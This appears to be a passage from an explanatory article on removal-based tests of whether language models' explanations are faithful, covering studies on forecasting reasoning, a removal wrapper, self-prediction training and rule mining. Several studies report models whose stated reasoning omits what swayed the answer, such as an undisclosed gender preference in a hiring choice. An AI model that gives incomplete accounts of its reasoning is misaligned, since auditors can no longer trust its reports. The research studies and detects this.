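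Madsen and colleagues warn that a failure is less informative than a pass, because another prompt might have produced a better explanation. A model may also fail because the evidence is spread over many words. The location questions depended on only two words, but a long review may contain dozens of mildly positive ones. A model that correctly named the five strongest would still fail if the others were enough for the label. A pass can also mislead, because a model that answers "unknown" whenever the text contains the marker would pass with any list of words. A pass therefore means more if redacting the same number of random words leaves the label unchanged.

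The researchers left out closed models such as GPT-4, partly because companies update them without offering a choice of version, so nobody could reproduce the results. They also feared that the licence terms could make them liable for damages if they published unfavourable findings.

Tan and colleagues did test a closed model, GPT-4o, along with Llama 3, but with a different procedure. They masked the words that the model had named and asked it to fill the gaps so that the sentiment would flip. The model then classified the new text in a separate step. The table shows how often the label changed in 100 reviews from each source when the model had simply been asked for its top words:

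| Reviews | Words named | GPT-4o | Llama 3 (70B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 11 words on average | 1 | 69% | 82% |
| Amazon | 3 | 93% | 96% |
| IMDb, 213 words on average | 3 | 44% | 65% |
| IMDb | 5 | 68% | 72% |

Like LIME-LLM, this procedure replaces words, but it chooses every replacement to oppose the original label, so it can flip a label that removal would leave unchanged. In the three-word review, removing "moving" leaves a score of 2.3, but replacing it with a word with a weight of −4 lowers the score to −1.7. The rates are therefore likely to be higher than removal would give, and without a comparison to randomly chosen words, we can't tell from them how well the models identified the important ones. The fall in the rates from short to long reviews is easier to interpret, since a long review has more words outside the masks to support the original label.

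Tan and colleagues also had the models write a minimally altered review with the opposite label before naming the important words. When the models named three words in each IMDb review, this step raised the rate from 65% to 70% for Llama 3 and from 44% to 46% for GPT-4o. These are differences of only five and two reviews out of 100.

### Evidence missing from the reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, used removal to check this reasoning in a model that reads news articles, predicts an event and gives a probability. Forecasting is not text classification, but prior knowledge is less of a problem in it because the model can't have memorised the outcome of a future event. The model was correct 86% to 94% of the time when the articles contained the right answer, and roughly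 30% of the time when they didn't.

The researchers removed one article at a time, making 1,303 removals across 354 questions. They averaged the stated probability over three answers for each version and compared the reasoning before and after the removal. Because the wording varies between runs, they counted a change in reasoning only if it was larger than the differences between repeated runs on the full set of articles. The probability moved by more than 0.05 in 460 cases, and in 107 of these (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it would have by chance. Across all removals, the change in probability had a rank correlation of only 0.215 with the change in reasoning.

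This doesn't show that the model concealed 107 articles. With only three answers per version, some shifts above 0.05 may be due to chance. The comparison also measured similarity of wording, and if two articles report the same fact and one is removed, the model can make the same argument from the other, with slightly less confidence.

Adding a misleading article produced different results. On 81.2% of 489 questions, the model's forecast shifted and its reasoning openly cited the article. The forecast shifted without any mention of the article on only 12 questions (2.5%). Part of the difference may be that a model can easily mention a new article in its reasoning but has no reason to mention one that isn't there.

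Sarfati and colleagues also trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal values and estimates whether the model's forecast is right. Across both experiments, changes in the probe's estimate had a rank correlation of 0.565 with changes in the stated probability. In the 107 cases where the reasoning stayed the same, the probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the forecast 78.5% of the time. An auditor who can read the model's internal values could therefore use such a probe to find removals worth examining, even when the written reasoning stays the same.

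### Removing what the explanation left out

Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, reverse the redaction test by removing everything that the explanation did not give as a reason. They start from an earlier experiment in which GPT-3.5 had to choose between two candidates for a nursing job. It preferred the woman, and still preferred the woman after the researchers swapped the candidates' genders. In 100 trials of each version, its explanations never gave gender as a reason. Luo and colleagues call an explanation incomplete if it omits something that influenced the answer, and unsound if it cites something that did not.

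The removal wrapper method has a second language model list the pieces of information in the question, mark those that the explanation gives as reasons, and delete the rest. The first model then answers the shortened question in a new session. If the explanation doesn't mention gender, for example, the final answer can't depend on gender, as long as the deletion removed every trace of it.

The effect was measured by correlating how much each piece of information influenced the answer with how often the explanation gave it as a reason. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two matched perfectly. In the first test, a factual question came with a hint from the user, such as saying they liked one of the options. The wrapper raised the correlation from 0.274 to 0.873 for Qwen3.5-9B and from 0.335 to 0.924 for Gemma-4-12B.

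Most of this gain follows from the design, since a deleted hint has no influence and the new explanation can't cite it. A less circular test measured whether the explanations helped another model predict the answers to related questions. The original explanations made that model's predictions worse, while the wrapper's explanations improved them, though the confidence intervals reached down to zero.

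Results were weaker on 100 questions designed to reveal social bias, each containing several pieces of information. The correlation rose from 0.622 to 0.819 for Gemma and from 0.733 to 0.803 for Qwen3.5-27B, but only from 0.780 to 0.786 for Qwen3.5-9B, and the intervals overlapped. For Qwen3.5-27B, the number of influential but unmentioned pieces of information fell from 12 to 6. The smallest Qwen model gave different reasons each time it answered the same question, so the wrapper kept deleting different things and created about as many new hidden influences as it removed.

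The wrapper changes the answer to fit the explanation. This is useful in hiring, where gender shouldn't affect the decision at all. An auditor can't use it to learn why the model gave its first answer, but if the label changes after the deletion, that is good evidence that the first explanation was incomplete.

### Training a model to predict removals

If a model's own explanations are often wrong about the effect of removing words, researchers can train it on the results of real removals. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "Hint: A" at the end, and recorded its answers with and without the hint, which differed about half the time. They then trained a copy of the model to predict whether removing the hint would change the original model's answer, and what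 the new answer would be.

| Model making the prediction | Whole prediction correct | New answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 90.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 35.3% |

The untrained model predicted a change only 8.6% of the time. Li and colleagues attribute the gap between the two trained models to what they call privileged access, a model's ability to use its own internal workings to explain itself. The gap may have a simpler explanation in this task. To predict Qwen's answer without the hint, a copy of Qwen only has to answer the question as usual, while Llama has to guess what a different model would say.

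The method resembles Jevidence, which learns to predict leave-one-out values from attention weights. Once trained, the model can predict the effect of a removal in one call. But the experiment removed only hints, always from the end of the question, so it doesn't show that a model could predict the effect of deleting an arbitrary word from a review. Li and colleagues recommend checking such predictions against experiments when the stakes are high.

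### From single deletions to rules

Removal usually explains one decision at a time. In *J-Miner*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) look for a short rule that describes all of a fine-tuned classifier's decisions, then test it with deletions. Their method needs access to the model's internals. It translates the internal values at each text position into the words they most strongly point to, then selects the 16 words whose appearance best separates the two labels. The rule adds up weights for these words, like the simple classifier in the first section, but the words need not be in the text. For example, in a negative comment about a film that was "soooo bad", the internal values at "soooo" pointed to "amazing".

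The classifiers were versions of Qwen3.5-0.8B fine-tuned for six tasks with two labels each. The 16-word rules gave the same label as the classifier for 88.8% of new texts on average, from 75.0% for sarcasm to 98.3% for spam. Rules based on 16 words that literally occurred in the texts did so for only 71.7%. This may help explain why lists of highly weighted words, like the one Martens and Provost examined, are poor summaries of a classifier.

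Gao and colleagues tested whether the rules pointed to text that mattered. For each text, they took the word that contributed most to the rule's result and predicted which way the classifier's score would move without it. They then deleted the parts of the text where that word had appeared in the internal values, and compared the effect with that of deleting the same number of random words. In all six tasks, the score moved in the predicted direction more often after the targeted deletions than after the random ones, by 6.73 to 21.46 percentage points (12.45 on average).

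In one toxic comment, the internal values at the words "dark" and "shameless" pointed to "hate". Deleting those two words lowered the classifier's score from 7.00 to −6.13 and flipped the label, while deleting "won" and "best" did not.

The 12.45 points measure how often the score moved the right way, not how often the label flipped. Gao and colleagues also point out that deleting a word can change several of the rule's inputs at once, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of any one input. Random deletion is also a weak baseline, since most reasonable attribution methods should beat it. Deleting the words with the largest leave-one-out values would be a harder comparison and show whether the rule finds anything that simple removal misses.
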